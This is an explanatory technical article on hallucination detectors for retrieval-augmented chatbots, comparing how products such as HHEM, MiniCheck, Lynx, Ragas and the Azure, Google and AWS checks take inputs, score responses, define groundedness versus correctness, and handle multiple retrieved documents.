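# Hallucination detectors for retrieval-grounded answers: what they check and what inputs they need

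## What a hallucination detector receives and returns

A hallucination detector is a program or model that judges whether the documents given to a language model support its answer. It is usually part of a system that answers questions from a particular collection of texts, such as a support chatbot that uses a company's help pages. Language models in these systems sometimes add details that appear in none of the documents or that contradict them. Engineers call these details hallucinations.

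The standard design for these systems is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model alone can draw only on its training data, which leaves out private files and anything more recent. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* presents RAG as the remedy, with software that finds the relevant information and inserts it into the model's prompt. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into two steps, retrieving text relevant to a query and then generating an answer from that text. Nothing in the second step forces the model to stay within the text, so it can combine two passages wrongly or use something from its training.

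The detector adds a third step, after the model has written the response and, in a live system, before the user sees it. Google's detector takes less than half a second, according to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, so a chatbot can call it on every response and filter out the bad ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets developers either block a response that fails or only record the result, according to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. AWS warns that when a chatbot streams its answer as the model writes it, the user may see all of an irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

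### The fields and the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return a coffee machine if I've opened the box?" The search step finds two passages. One reads, "Customers may return coffee machines within 30 days of delivery, even if they have opened the box." The other reads, "We refund the original card within ten working days of receiving the item." The model then answers, "Yes, you can return an opened coffee machine within 30 days of delivery. We refund your card within ten working days of receiving it, and return shipping is free."

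The customer's message is the *question*, the two passages are the *context*, and the chatbot's answer is the *response*. The context supports everything in the response except the free shipping, since neither passage mentions shipping costs. A detector that checks for this support should therefore flag the response, even if the shop does pay for returns.

These detectors don't take the correct answer as input, since a live chatbot wouldn't have it. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), a survey and benchmark of detectors, calls such methods reference-free. Other detectors need more than text. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, covers methods that compare several sampled answers, use the model's own probabilities, or examine its internal states.

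Seven text-based detectors come up repeatedly, and each maker uses its own terms. HHEM comes from Vectara, a company that sells a RAG platform. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a family of small checking models, and Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* describes a larger successor. Lynx comes from Patronus AI. Ragas is a software library whose main hallucination check, described in Ragas' *Faithfulness*, uses a language model as the judge. The other three are cloud services from Google, AWS and Microsoft. The field names for Microsoft's Azure service appear in its *Text Groundedness Detection Operations*.

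| Detector | Context | Question | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara HHEM | premise; also evidence, facts | none | hypothesis | score from 0 to 1 |
| Bespoke Labs MiniCheck | document (`docs`) | none | claim (`claims`) | 1 = supported, 0 = unsupported |
| Patronus AI Lynx | `DOCUMENT`, filled from `context` | `QUESTION` | `ANSWER` | PASS or FAIL, with reasoning |
| Ragas Faithfulness | `retrieved_contexts` | `user_input` | `response` | share of claims supported, 0 to 1 |
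| Microsoft Azure | `groundingSources` | `qna.query`, required only for question answering | `text` | `ungroundedDetected`, true or false |
| Google Cloud check grounding | `facts`, each with a `factText` | none | `answerCandidate` | support score from 0 to 1 |
| AWS contextual grounding | grounding source | query | content to guard | grounding score and relevance score |

Google uses "facts" to mean whatever text the developer supplies, whether or not it is true. In MiniCheck, a "claim" is one sentence, so the shop's two-sentence response would go in as two claims.

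The detectors also count claims differently. If Ragas split the shop's response into three claims (the return window, the refund, the shipping), two would have support and the score would be 0.67. Google treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for a partly supported one, so the same response should score about 0.5. In a similar example from Google's documentation, the response "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets a support score of 0.54, although the supplied text names Winslet as a star.

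Detectors even differ on whether a high score is good or bad. A 1 from MiniCheck means that the document supports the sentence, but in *HalluMix*, a benchmark by Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), a 1 means that the response is hallucinated. Azure returns `true` for an ungrounded response, along with a number named `ungroundedPercentage`, yet Microsoft's reference defines a 1 in that field as "entirely grounded content". Anyone who compares detectors must first convert their outputs to the same scale, because reading one backwards would make a good detector look terrible.

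### Entailment

The central idea of most of these detectors comes from an older task called natural language inference. In that task, a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means that a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. *Contradiction* means that the premise rules out the hypothesis, and *neutral* means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The shop's passages entail "You can return an opened coffee machine," contradict "You have 60 days to return it," and are neutral on "Return shipping is free."

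The makers acknowledge that their detectors draw on natural language inference. Microsoft built its detector by fine-tuning a language model on that task. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* also calls what its model measures "textual entailment", and Google counts a claim as grounded only when the facts entail all of it. Lynx does not use the inference labels, but under its recommended prompt, the answer must not add new information or contradict the document. These two rules correspond to the labels "neutral" and "contradiction".

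A yes-or-no detector has to merge these two labels. Tang and colleagues labelled both "unsupported" in MiniCheck's training data, and noted that contradictions were rare in their benchmark. Emery and colleagues relabelled inference datasets the same way for HalluMix. Merging the labels loses some information. A shop might care more about a chatbot that states the wrong return window than about one that adds an unconfirmed perk, but "unsupported" doesn't distinguish between them.

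Entailment runs in one direction, because the premise may contain more information than the hypothesis but not less. In Vectara's example, "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States", but the reverse fails because a visitor to the United States may not have gone to Iowa. HHEM's scores follow this pattern. The score is 0.65 when the premise is "I am in California" and the hypothesis is "I am in United States", and 0.13 when the two are swapped.

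So a response can leave out most of the context and still count as supported, but one added detail is enough to make it unsupported. If a developer puts the context and the response in each other's fields, no error message appears. The detector then tests whether a short answer supports several long passages. The answer almost never does, so the detector flags nearly everything.

The detector's score is not supposed to depend on world knowledge. Given the premise "The capital of France is Berlin", HHEM scores the hypothesis "The capital of France is Paris" at 0.01. Vectara describes this as a common type of RAG error, in which the model answers from its training instead of the retrieved text and happens to be right.

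### Scoring a detector

Researchers measure a detector by running it on responses whose correct labels they already know and counting how many it gets right and wrong. Suppose a test has 100 responses, 20 of them hallucinated. "Hallucinated" is the positive class, meaning the class the detector is meant to find.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16 | 4 |
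| Supported | 8 | 72 |

Five common measures follow from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (16 + 72) / 100 = 0.88 |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are hallucinated | 16 / 24 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags | 16 / 20 = 0.80 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73 |
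| Balanced accuracy | average of the shares right among hallucinated and among supported responses | (16/20 + 72/80) / 2 = 0.85 |

Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this test, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. HaluBench, the benchmark that Ravi and colleagues built for Lynx, includes 900 responses from an earlier dataset called RAGTruth, 160 of which contain hallucinations. Passing all 900 would give an accuracy of 82%. Patronus AI reports 79.9% on RAGTruth for version 1.1 of its smaller Lynx model and 84.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If those percentages are plain accuracy, as they appear to be, the smaller Lynx scored slightly lower than a detector that passes every response, although it may well have caught many hallucinations.

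F1 has a different weakness: it ignores the 72 supported responses that the detector correctly passed, so it depends on which class is treated as positive. If "supported" were the positive class, the same verdicts would give an F1 of 0.92 instead of 0.73, while accuracy and balanced accuracy would not change. F1 also always lies between precision and recall, which helps in checking published tables. Vectara's model card lists an F1 of 90.47% for the first version of HHEM on one benchmark, but the recall of 70.81% and precision of 67.27% listed beside it give an F1 of about 69%.

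### Thresholds and AUROC

All five measures depend on a threshold, the score below which a response counts as hallucinated. Raising it makes the detector flag more responses, so recall rises or stays level and precision usually falls. HHEM's score of 0.65 for the California pair passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7, though any human reader would call the hypothesis supported. Detectors that return only a verdict, such as Lynx with its PASS or FAIL, have a built-in threshold that the developer can't change.

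Researchers sometimes set different thresholds for the same detector. In the Lynx paper, Ravi and colleagues counted a Ragas score as a hallucination only if it was below 0.5. In the HalluMix paper, Emery and colleagues counted any score below 1, so a single unsupported claim was enough. Ragas' documentation includes an example of a low-faithfulness answer that gets Einstein's country of birth right but the date wrong, and scores 0.5. Only the HalluMix threshold would count that answer as a hallucination. Ravi and colleagues concluded that Ragas performs poorly at finding hallucinations, but their lenient threshold may explain at least part of that result.

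AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of supported responses wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

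The four counts above are not enough to calculate the AUROC. The test has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one hallucinated and one supported response. The detector certainly ranked 16 × 72 = 1,152 of them correctly and 4 × 8 = 32 wrongly, because the threshold falls between the two scores in each of these pairs. The other 416 pairs have both scores on the same side of the threshold, so their order depends on the exact scores. Leaving ties aside, the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. A detector that returns only PASS or FAIL provides no scores, so it yields a single point on the curve. A shop also needs a threshold before it can block anything, and a high AUROC doesn't help it choose one.

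None of these measures corrects for differences in what the detectors received. In the coffee machine example, HHEM would get the two passages joined into one text, plus the response. Lynx would also get the customer's question, and MiniCheck would get one sentence of the response at a time. A benchmark that stores its examples in one format has to convert them for any detector that takes a different format. HalluMix, for example, stores a list of documents and a response but no question, so Emery and colleagues entered "None" as the question for detectors that required one. They also joined the documents into a single text for HHEM and Lynx.

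Two detectors' scores are not directly comparable if the detectors received different inputs, even when the examples and correct labels are identical. If Lynx scores lower than another detector on a benchmark whose conversion left out the question, Lynx may be the weaker model, or it may have needed the question. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

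## Groundedness, correctness and relevance

Two detectors can give different results for the same question, context and response because their makers define hallucination differently. The definitions draw on three properties. A response is *grounded* if the context supports every claim in it. It is *correct* if it is a right answer to the question, whatever the context contains. It is *relevant* if it addresses the question, even if the answer is wrong.

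In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) separate groundedness, which they call source faithfulness, from factuality by the evidence each depends on. Groundedness depends on the supplied text, and factuality depends on knowledge of the world at a given time. For example, if the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week, "You can return it within 30 days" is now incorrect, but it is still grounded in any old help page that the search step retrieves.

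A correct response has to address the question, so it is always relevant. Some authors call any true response "correct", even if it has nothing to do with the question, so the examples below keep truth separate from correctness.

### AWS's grounding and relevance scores

AWS illustrates its two scores with the context "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and the question "What is the capital of Japan?"

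| Response | Grounded | True | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | yes | yes | yes |
| The capital of Japan is London | no | no | yes |
| The capital of UK is London | yes | yes | no |
| It is raining outside | no | depends on the weather | no |

A response can have one of these properties without the other two. If a user asks a chatbot about Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant, but false and ungrounded. On a wet day, "It is raining outside" is true, but irrelevant and ungrounded. A response can be grounded but false only if the context contains a mistake. If the context also included "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a chatbot that repeated this sentence would be giving a grounded response that is false and irrelevant.

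AWS's second example is a bank chatbot. According to its source text, opening a checking account is free and keeping one costs $10 a month. Domestic transfers are free, international transfers cost 1%, and the charge for late credit card payments is 23.99%.

| The customer asks about | The chatbot's response | Grounded | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| fees for a checking account | lists the opening, monthly and transfer fees | yes | yes |
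| the transaction charge on a credit card | gives it as 23.99% | no | yes |
| charges for using a checking account | gives the late-payment charge on a credit card, 23.99% | yes | no |
| charges for using a checking account | gives a brokerage charge of $0.50 per trade | no | no |

Two of these responses contain the figure 23.99%, but only one is grounded. The source gives 23.99% as the charge for late payments and lists no transaction charge for credit cards. A check that only matched numbers would pass both responses.

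The relevance and grounding scores also treat mixed responses differently. AWS processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. For grounding, any information that isn't in the source counts against the response. A good answer can therefore still pass both checks even if it includes facts from the source that don't answer the question.

### Paris and Berlin

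Vectara gives an example of a response that is true and relevant but ungrounded, a case missing from both AWS examples. The context names Berlin as the capital of France, and a user asks for the capital. The answer "Paris" is correct but ungrounded, and Vectara calls it "factual but hallucinated". A groundedness detector that works as intended will flag this answer and pass "Berlin", which is incorrect but matches the context.

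This looks strange only because everyone knows the capital of France. Suppose the shop's help page gives a return period of 45 days, and the chatbot answers "30 days" because many other shops have that rule. The detector should trust the page over general knowledge, and its inputs give it no way to tell this case from the one about France.

### Three definitions of hallucination

Ravi and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that the context does not support when read together with the question. They accept that an answer therefore counts as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the answer is wrong or the search step retrieved irrelevant text. They leave factual accuracy out of scope because users' own documents may conflict with outside sources.

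In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Ashish Sardana uses "hallucination" for any incorrect response, on the grounds that correctness is "what ultimately matters to users". By this definition, Berlin is the hallucination and Paris is not. The benchmark's labels don't entirely follow this definition, because in ELI5, one of its six datasets, the faults that make a response "incorrect" include claims that the retrieved context does not support.

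AWS measures grounding and relevance separately but calls a failure of either a "hallucination". If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, AWS treats a response that scores below 0.7 on either measure as a hallucination and blocks it. "The capital of UK is London" would therefore be a hallucination if it didn't answer the user's question, even though it is true and the source contains it. AWS also describes grounding as being "factually accurate based on the source", which can sound like a promise that the response is true. But the check uses no facts beyond the source, so it would also pass a false response that the source supports.

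Many papers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't all define "extrinsic" the same way. Ravi and colleagues use it for content that conflicts with reality, while Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, use it for content that the context can't verify. If the shop really does pay for return shipping, the chatbot's unsupported claim of free return shipping is an extrinsic hallucination under Chen and colleagues' definition but not under Ravi and colleagues'.

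### One product, two standards

AWS sells its grounding check in two tiers. In the Classic tier, anything the source does not state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier accepts responses that contain such inferences or phrasing.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what a checking account costs per year, and it answers, "Happy to help! That comes to $120." The source gives only the monthly fee of $10. Classic should lower the response's score for both the greeting and the multiplication, while Standard should accept the response. If Classic scored it 0.6 and Standard scored it 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 would block the response in Classic and pass it in Standard.

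Classic is therefore stricter than entailment, since a fee of $10 a month entails a fee of $120 a year. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard when Classic blocks too many valid responses because the application summarizes or reasons about its source instead of restating it.

AWS warns that the same response can get different scores in the Classic and Standard tiers, and it tells developers to retest their thresholds after switching. Developers can also switch by accident, because Classic is the default and AWS's update command replaces the whole policy. An update that omits the tier setting puts a Standard guardrail back on Classic. Anyone who publishes a benchmark result for AWS should name the tier and the threshold.

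### Five hard cases

Two other groups of researchers wrote rules for human annotators labelling real responses, which cover cases that the shorter definitions leave open. Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved text. Their annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (text that makes no claim bearing on the question, such as a remark about how the model reached its answer). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial AI tools for legal research on more than 200 questions. They call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. They class refusals and correct answers without citations as "incomplete" instead.

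| Case | Ravi and colleagues | Sardana | AWS | Chen and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but absent from the context | hallucinated | not hallucinated | low grounding, high relevance | unfaithful | incomplete if uncited, hallucinated if the citation does not support it |
| Grounded in a false document | faithful | hallucinated | high grounding, high relevance | faithful | hallucinated |
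| Grounded but off the question | faithful | probably hallucinated | high grounding, low relevance | faithful | incomplete |
| Reasonable inference | faithful, judging by their test data | not hallucinated if right | lower grounding in Classic, accepted in Standard | faithful | accurate if right and properly cited |
| Refusal to answer | not defined | not defined | not defined | separate flag | incomplete |

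No two columns match, and no case gets the same treatment throughout.

An answer can be true even when the retrieved context doesn't support it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg includes a figure of over 50,000 casualties. Historians give similar figures, but the context gives none, so the entire answer is unfaithful under the annotators' rules. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a similar case about making sesame milk, in which the annotator labelled the answer a hallucination while noting that it "might be correct". Sardana's definition would accept both answers if they are correct.

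A retrieved document can support a wrong answer. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer was wrong because the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, but the tool linked to a real decision that describes the test and that no court has overturned. A detector that compared the answer with that decision could reasonably pass it. Magesh and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination, and they regard such errors as potentially more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer who clicks the link finds a genuine source. Chen and colleagues instead tell annotators to mark a claim "Supported" if the article supports it, even when the claim is clearly wrong.

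Magesh and colleagues call a response misgrounded if it accurately reports a retrieved decision from the wrong jurisdiction, though they acknowledge that computer scientists would call it grounded. Their hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for the legal tools therefore include search failures, which a groundedness detector is not designed to find.

Chen and colleagues tell annotators not to penalize a supported answer for irrelevance. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, instead counts any unmet requirement of the query as a faithfulness hallucination. In its example, a user asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated. The survey classifies an answer that gives the right date but omits the opponent as a hallucination, though a lesser one. Magesh and colleagues would call the same partial answer correct.

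In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a ranking of language models, judges first decide whether a response is grounded, then disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), kept the second step because a model could otherwise earn a high score with short, evasive answers. A groundedness detector used alone has the same weakness, since a chatbot could pass every time by repeating one sentence from the context.

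Ravi and colleagues give no explicit rule about reasonable inferences from the text, but their benchmark includes questions that require arithmetic, such as calculating a financial ratio from a company's accounts. They label the original answers to these questions faithful, so an answer can be faithful without appearing in the text.

Deciding which inferences are reasonable is harder. Chen and colleagues accept "The company handles fulfillment logistics" when the context describes a company that picks, packs and ships products. They reject an answer that identifies Pete Docter as Pixar's Chief Creative Officer when the article gives his surname but not his first name or job. Their rule lets annotators look up general terms and concepts but not particular people, dates or events. Even Vectara's example needs some rule of this kind, because "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States"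 only for a reader who knows where Iowa is.

Trained annotators still disagreed often. On sentences with three independent votes, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a detector's apparent errors on such data are probably cases where people would also disagree.

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim for the context to support or contradict, so it passes under a definition that looks for unsupported claims. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, likewise labels cautious answers as free of hallucination. Passing a refusal is sensible when the context lacks the answer, as in the bank customer's question about credit card transactions. But a chatbot could avoid every hallucination by refusing every question. One of the legal tools, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which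 a hallucination rate alone would not show.

Some refusals make a claim about the context. For example, "Our help pages don't cover opened boxes" is false if the search step retrieved a passage on opened boxes. A detector that passed every refusal would miss this error.

### Testing a groundedness detector with correctness labels

Suppose that a benchmark contains 100 responses with the following true properties.

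| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 70 | 8 |
| Ungrounded | 7 | 15 |

A perfect groundedness detector flags the 22 ungrounded responses and nothing else. If the benchmark's labels record correctness, 7 of those flags count as false alarms because the responses are correct, and the 8 grounded but incorrect responses count as misses. Precision is then 15/22 (0.68), recall is 15/23 (0.65) and F1 is 0.67, even though the detector classified every response's groundedness correctly. A program that ignored the context but knew every fact would get a perfect score on these labels without being able to tell which claims were ungrounded.

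*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch on real answers. Under its faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under its correctness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific claim that is false. The two criteria disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

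The correctness criterion assumes that the reference is true, which is reasonable for a benchmark's answer key but not for retrieved documents. If the reference were "The capital of France is Berlin", even the correctness criterion would label the answer "Paris" a hallucination.

The researchers collected answers to 300 questions from each of three language models, and a human annotator judged all 900 for correctness. They then ran an entailment model with the benchmark's short reference answer as the premise and the language model's answer as the hypothesis. The entailment model flagged 395 of the 401 answers that the annotator had judged hallucinated, but also 468 of the 499 that the annotator had accepted. Its agreement with the annotator was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.03 and 0.05, while a second annotator agreed with the first at 0.81 on a subset.

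These figures overstate the problem for RAG. The references were short answers instead of retrieved passages, so they lacked nearly every detail a model might add. A bare name or date also can't entail a full sentence, so the entailment model probably flagged some answers that added nothing.

Two further experiments show more clearly that the definition of hallucination matters. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from answers judged under a faithfulness prompt, the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also had GPT-5.4 judge the same 900 answers under two prompts. It raised 381 false alarms and missed 4 hallucinations with the faithfulness prompt, compared with 76 false alarms and 47 misses with a prompt that defined hallucination by correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 84 false alarms with the faithfulness prompt, so models can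 also apply the same instruction differently.

TRIVIA+ shows that comparing an answer with a reference answer can reveal little about its groundedness. Chen and colleagues selected questions for which one large model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, expecting to find many hallucinations. Their annotators judged only 18.4% of that model's answers unfaithful to the context. Several papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed label an answer incorrect when it overlaps too little with the reference. Such a rule would have labeled nearly all of these answers incorrect, including the majority that were faithful to the context.

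The mismatch matters little when grounded answers are nearly always correct and ungrounded ones nearly always incorrect. Four of Sardana's six datasets come from HaluBench, for which Ravi and colleagues took correct, supported answers and had GPT-4o change some of them to conflict with the context. In one example, a passage describes a 42-yard field goal by the Chiefs and a 41-yard one by the Rams, and the altered answer names the Rams as the team with the longest kick. This answer is ungrounded and incorrect, so it gets the same label under either definition. Such data can be used to test detection of either ungrounded or incorrect answers, but not to test how a detector handles an answer that repeats an outdated help page or adds a true claim missing from the context.

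### Whether users care only about correctness

Sardana's argument is strong. A customer who misses a return deadline because a chatbot accurately quoted an outdated help page has still been misled. A shop that wants to know how often its chatbot misleads people should count incorrect answers, whatever their cause.

But a detector that reads only the question, context and response cannot tell that a help page is out of date. It could use general knowledge, which would catch the Berlin error but would also cast doubt on an accurate but unusual return period. The detector can check whether the response follows from the documents. If it does, and the documents are accurate, the response is true. If it is also relevant, it is correct. Checking groundedness is therefore a practical way to work towards correctness, provided that someone keeps the documents accurate.

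A correct but ungrounded answer is also worth flagging. If the chatbot's claim that return shipping is free is correct only by chance, the customer can't check it against the help page, and the chatbot's answer about the next product may be wrong. The problem is worse for lawyers when a tool gives a correct answer with a citation that doesn't support it, because they may rely on that citation in court.

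The shop can deal with an ungrounded answer by changing the model or its instructions, or by blocking the response. If an answer is grounded but wrong, the shop has to correct the help page or stop the search step from retrieving it. Until it does, every customer who asks the same question is likely to get the same wrong answer, and a groundedness detector will pass it each time.

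## Context as one text or as a list of documents

A search step usually returns several passages, but many detectors have a single field for the context. A developer can join the passages into one text, or run the detector once per passage and then combine the scores. If f is the detector's support score, d1 to dk are the documents and r is the response, the two methods are:

- Joint reading: f(d1 + d2 + ... + dk, r)
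- Separate reading: max over i of f(di, r)

The plus signs mean placing the texts one after another. Taking the maximum means a response passes if any single document supports it. A service that accepts a list of documents also has to combine them, and its makers don't always say how. The method of combining them can change the verdict for the same detector, documents and response.

### Split evidence and conflicting documents

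Suppose the shop sorts its products into classes. One help page reads, "The Barista 200 is a Class B appliance." Another reads, "Customers may return Class B appliances within 14 days." The chatbot answers, "You can return the Barista 200 within 14 days." The two pages together support this answer, but neither does so alone. With hypothetical scores and a threshold of 0.5, the results might look like this:

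| Context | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Class page alone | 0.06 | |
| Returns page alone | 0.21 | |
| Separate reading (maximum) | 0.21 | flagged |
| Joint reading | 0.94 | passes |

Reading the pages separately causes a false alarm. A more accurate detector would not fix this, because the returns page doesn't mention the Barista 200 and so should get a low score. The detector needs to read both pages together.

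The same thing can happen without any chain of reasoning. The shop's earlier answer took the return window from one passage and the refund time from another. Even if the unsupported claim about free shipping were removed, a detector that reads the passages separately would still flag the answer, because neither passage alone supports all of it. Reading passages separately therefore suits single sentences or claims better than whole responses.

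Suppose the search step finds two versions of the returns page. The current one gives customers 30 days, and an old one that nobody deleted gives them 14. The chatbot answers "30 days".

| Context | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current page alone | 0.97 | |
| Old page alone | 0.02 | |
| Separate reading (maximum) | 0.97 | passes |
| Joint reading | 0.55 | passes narrowly |

Taking the maximum hides the conflict, since the score would be the same if the old page did not exist. A chatbot that answered "14 days" would also pass. Joint reading at least gives the detector both pages, but a context that contradicts itself has no obviously right score, so the 0.55 could just as easily have been 0.1 or 0.9.

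The lowest score doesn't reliably identify a conflict, because an unrelated page can score as low as a contradictory one. A page about gift cards, for example, might score 0.02 because it doesn't mention returns. A yes-or-no detector can't separate the two cases, though an inference model with all three labels could. Averaging the scores doesn't work either. One supporting page at 0.97 and four unrelated pages at 0.02 average 0.21, so the detector would flag a well-supported answer.

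Checking the response against each document separately also gives an unsupported response more chances to pass. Suppose a detector wrongly passes 5% of unsupported responses when it compares them with one document. With ten documents and independent errors, about 40% would pass at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Real errors are probably not independent, because the same response appears in all ten comparisons, so the true share is likely to be lower, though it can't fall below 5%.

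### HHEM-2.1-Open

HHEM-2.1-Open, the publicly downloadable version of Vectara's detector, has no field for a list of passages, although Vectara describes the context in a RAG system as several pieces of text. A developer can submit many pairs of premise and hypothesis in one call, but the model scores each pair separately. A developer who submitted ten passages as ten pairs would therefore get ten scores and have to take the highest. To check the passages together, the developer joins them into one premise.

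The recommended way to run the model is the `predict()` function, which works in four steps. Its source code is in a blog post by Capelle (2025), *Custom Huggingface Pipeline*.

1. The function places both texts in a fixed template. The template opens with a padding marker, a token that normally fills empty space, followed by the question "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" The premise and the hypothesis come next, each after its own label.
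2. A small language model, based on Google's Flan-T5, converts the filled template into one vector per token. Each vector can reflect the whole text, so the model compares the premise and the hypothesis directly.
3. A final layer turns each vector into two numbers, one for the label "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". The function keeps only the two numbers at the first position, which belongs to the padding marker.
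4. A softmax converts these two numbers, a and b, into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the probability of "consistent", e^b / (e^a + e^b). If b is larger than a by 2, the score is 0.88.

`predict()` adds the template automatically. Many developers instead run models through `pipeline`, a general-purpose function in the Transformers library that does not add it. Vectara prints the template on its model card so that these developers can insert it by hand.

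The first version of HHEM put a separator marker between the document and the summary. After Vectara changed the model, a user whose code still used the marker reported an error in *New Commit Causing Inference Error*, a discussion started by izimmerman. A Vectara employee replied that the marker no longer worked and that a prompt template had replaced it.

That user got an error, but the code on the current model card loads the tokenizer separately, which should let `pipeline` accept any string, with or without the template. A developer who forgot the template would then get an ordinary-looking score instead of an error, even though the input is unlike those HHEM was trained on. In a benchmark, this mistake could make HHEM look like a weak detector.

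The `pipeline` function can also return only the more likely label and its probability. For Vectara's example with Berlin in the premise and Paris in the hypothesis, it returns "hallucinated" with a probability of about 0.99. A script that saves only the probability would record this unsupported answer as almost perfectly supported.

HHEM's score is not the share of claims that the source supports. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a two-sentence summary of the film *Boyhood*. The source supports the second sentence, about a boy growing up in Texas, but doesn't mention the director or the writers named in the first. The commercial version of HHEM-2.1 scores this summary at 0.26, although the source supports half of its sentences. The first open version of HHEM scored it at 0.98.

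A score below 1 doesn't always indicate a fault. In the discussion *Score Generation Discrepancy in vectara/hallucination_evaluation_model*, the user dhruv01 reported that a pair of identical sentences scored about 0.93. A Vectara employee suggested that the training data might be responsible. Much of it came from summarization, where the hypothesis is usually shorter than the premise, so the score may partly reflect how well the hypothesis summarizes the premise. A threshold of 0.95 could therefore block exact quotations.

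### MiniCheck

MiniCheck compares one sentence with one document at a time. For several documents, the MiniCheck paper counts the sentence as supported if at least one of them supports it. This assumes that no sentence needs evidence from two documents. Tang and colleagues note that a developer could instead join the documents into one text, but they found this unnecessary in their datasets.

Earlier detectors struggled with sentences that contain several facts and with facts whose evidence is spread over several sentences of a document. To address both problems, MiniCheck's training data includes about 14,000 generated examples that require both skills, half from each of two generation methods.

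The first method starts with a claim and generates documents for it. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then writes a document containing all of these sentences. To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out.

One of their claims gives the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium as 3,000. The supporting document gives an earlier capacity of 1,500 and mentions a renovation that doubled it. The other document gives the same earlier figure but omits the renovation. A model has to combine two sentences to solve the example, because neither document contains the number 3,000.

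The second method starts with real news articles. The researchers cut each one into three chunks, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each chunk. They delete each chunk's sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 check whether the remaining text still supports the summary. They also pair each summary with the article's other two chunks. Those chunks cover the same story but often lack the evidence for the summary, like a search result that is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

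Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, a dataset of inference problems that earlier models had gotten wrong. The best of the resulting detectors, MiniCheck-FT5, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on a benchmark of ten datasets, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. When the researchers trained it on the ANLI data alone, without their own synthetic examples, its accuracy fell to 59.9%. The synthetic examples helped even though, in a sample of 80, about a fifth of their labels disagreed with the final judgment of three human annotators.

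#### Long documents

MiniCheck-FT5 cuts a long document into chunks of about 500 words, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score. It therefore checks the parts of a single long document separately too. In two of the ten benchmark datasets, the documents average about 1,700 and 1,800 words, or roughly four chunks. If the shop's policy were one long document that defined Class B in its first paragraph and gave the return period for Class B in its last, MiniCheck-FT5 could miss the connection, just as it would if the two facts were on separate pages.

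The larger model from Bespoke Labs uses chunks of up to 32,000 tokens by default, so most retrieved contexts would fit into one chunk. Developers can change this limit with `chunk_size`, and Bespoke Labs says a different size may work better for some uses.

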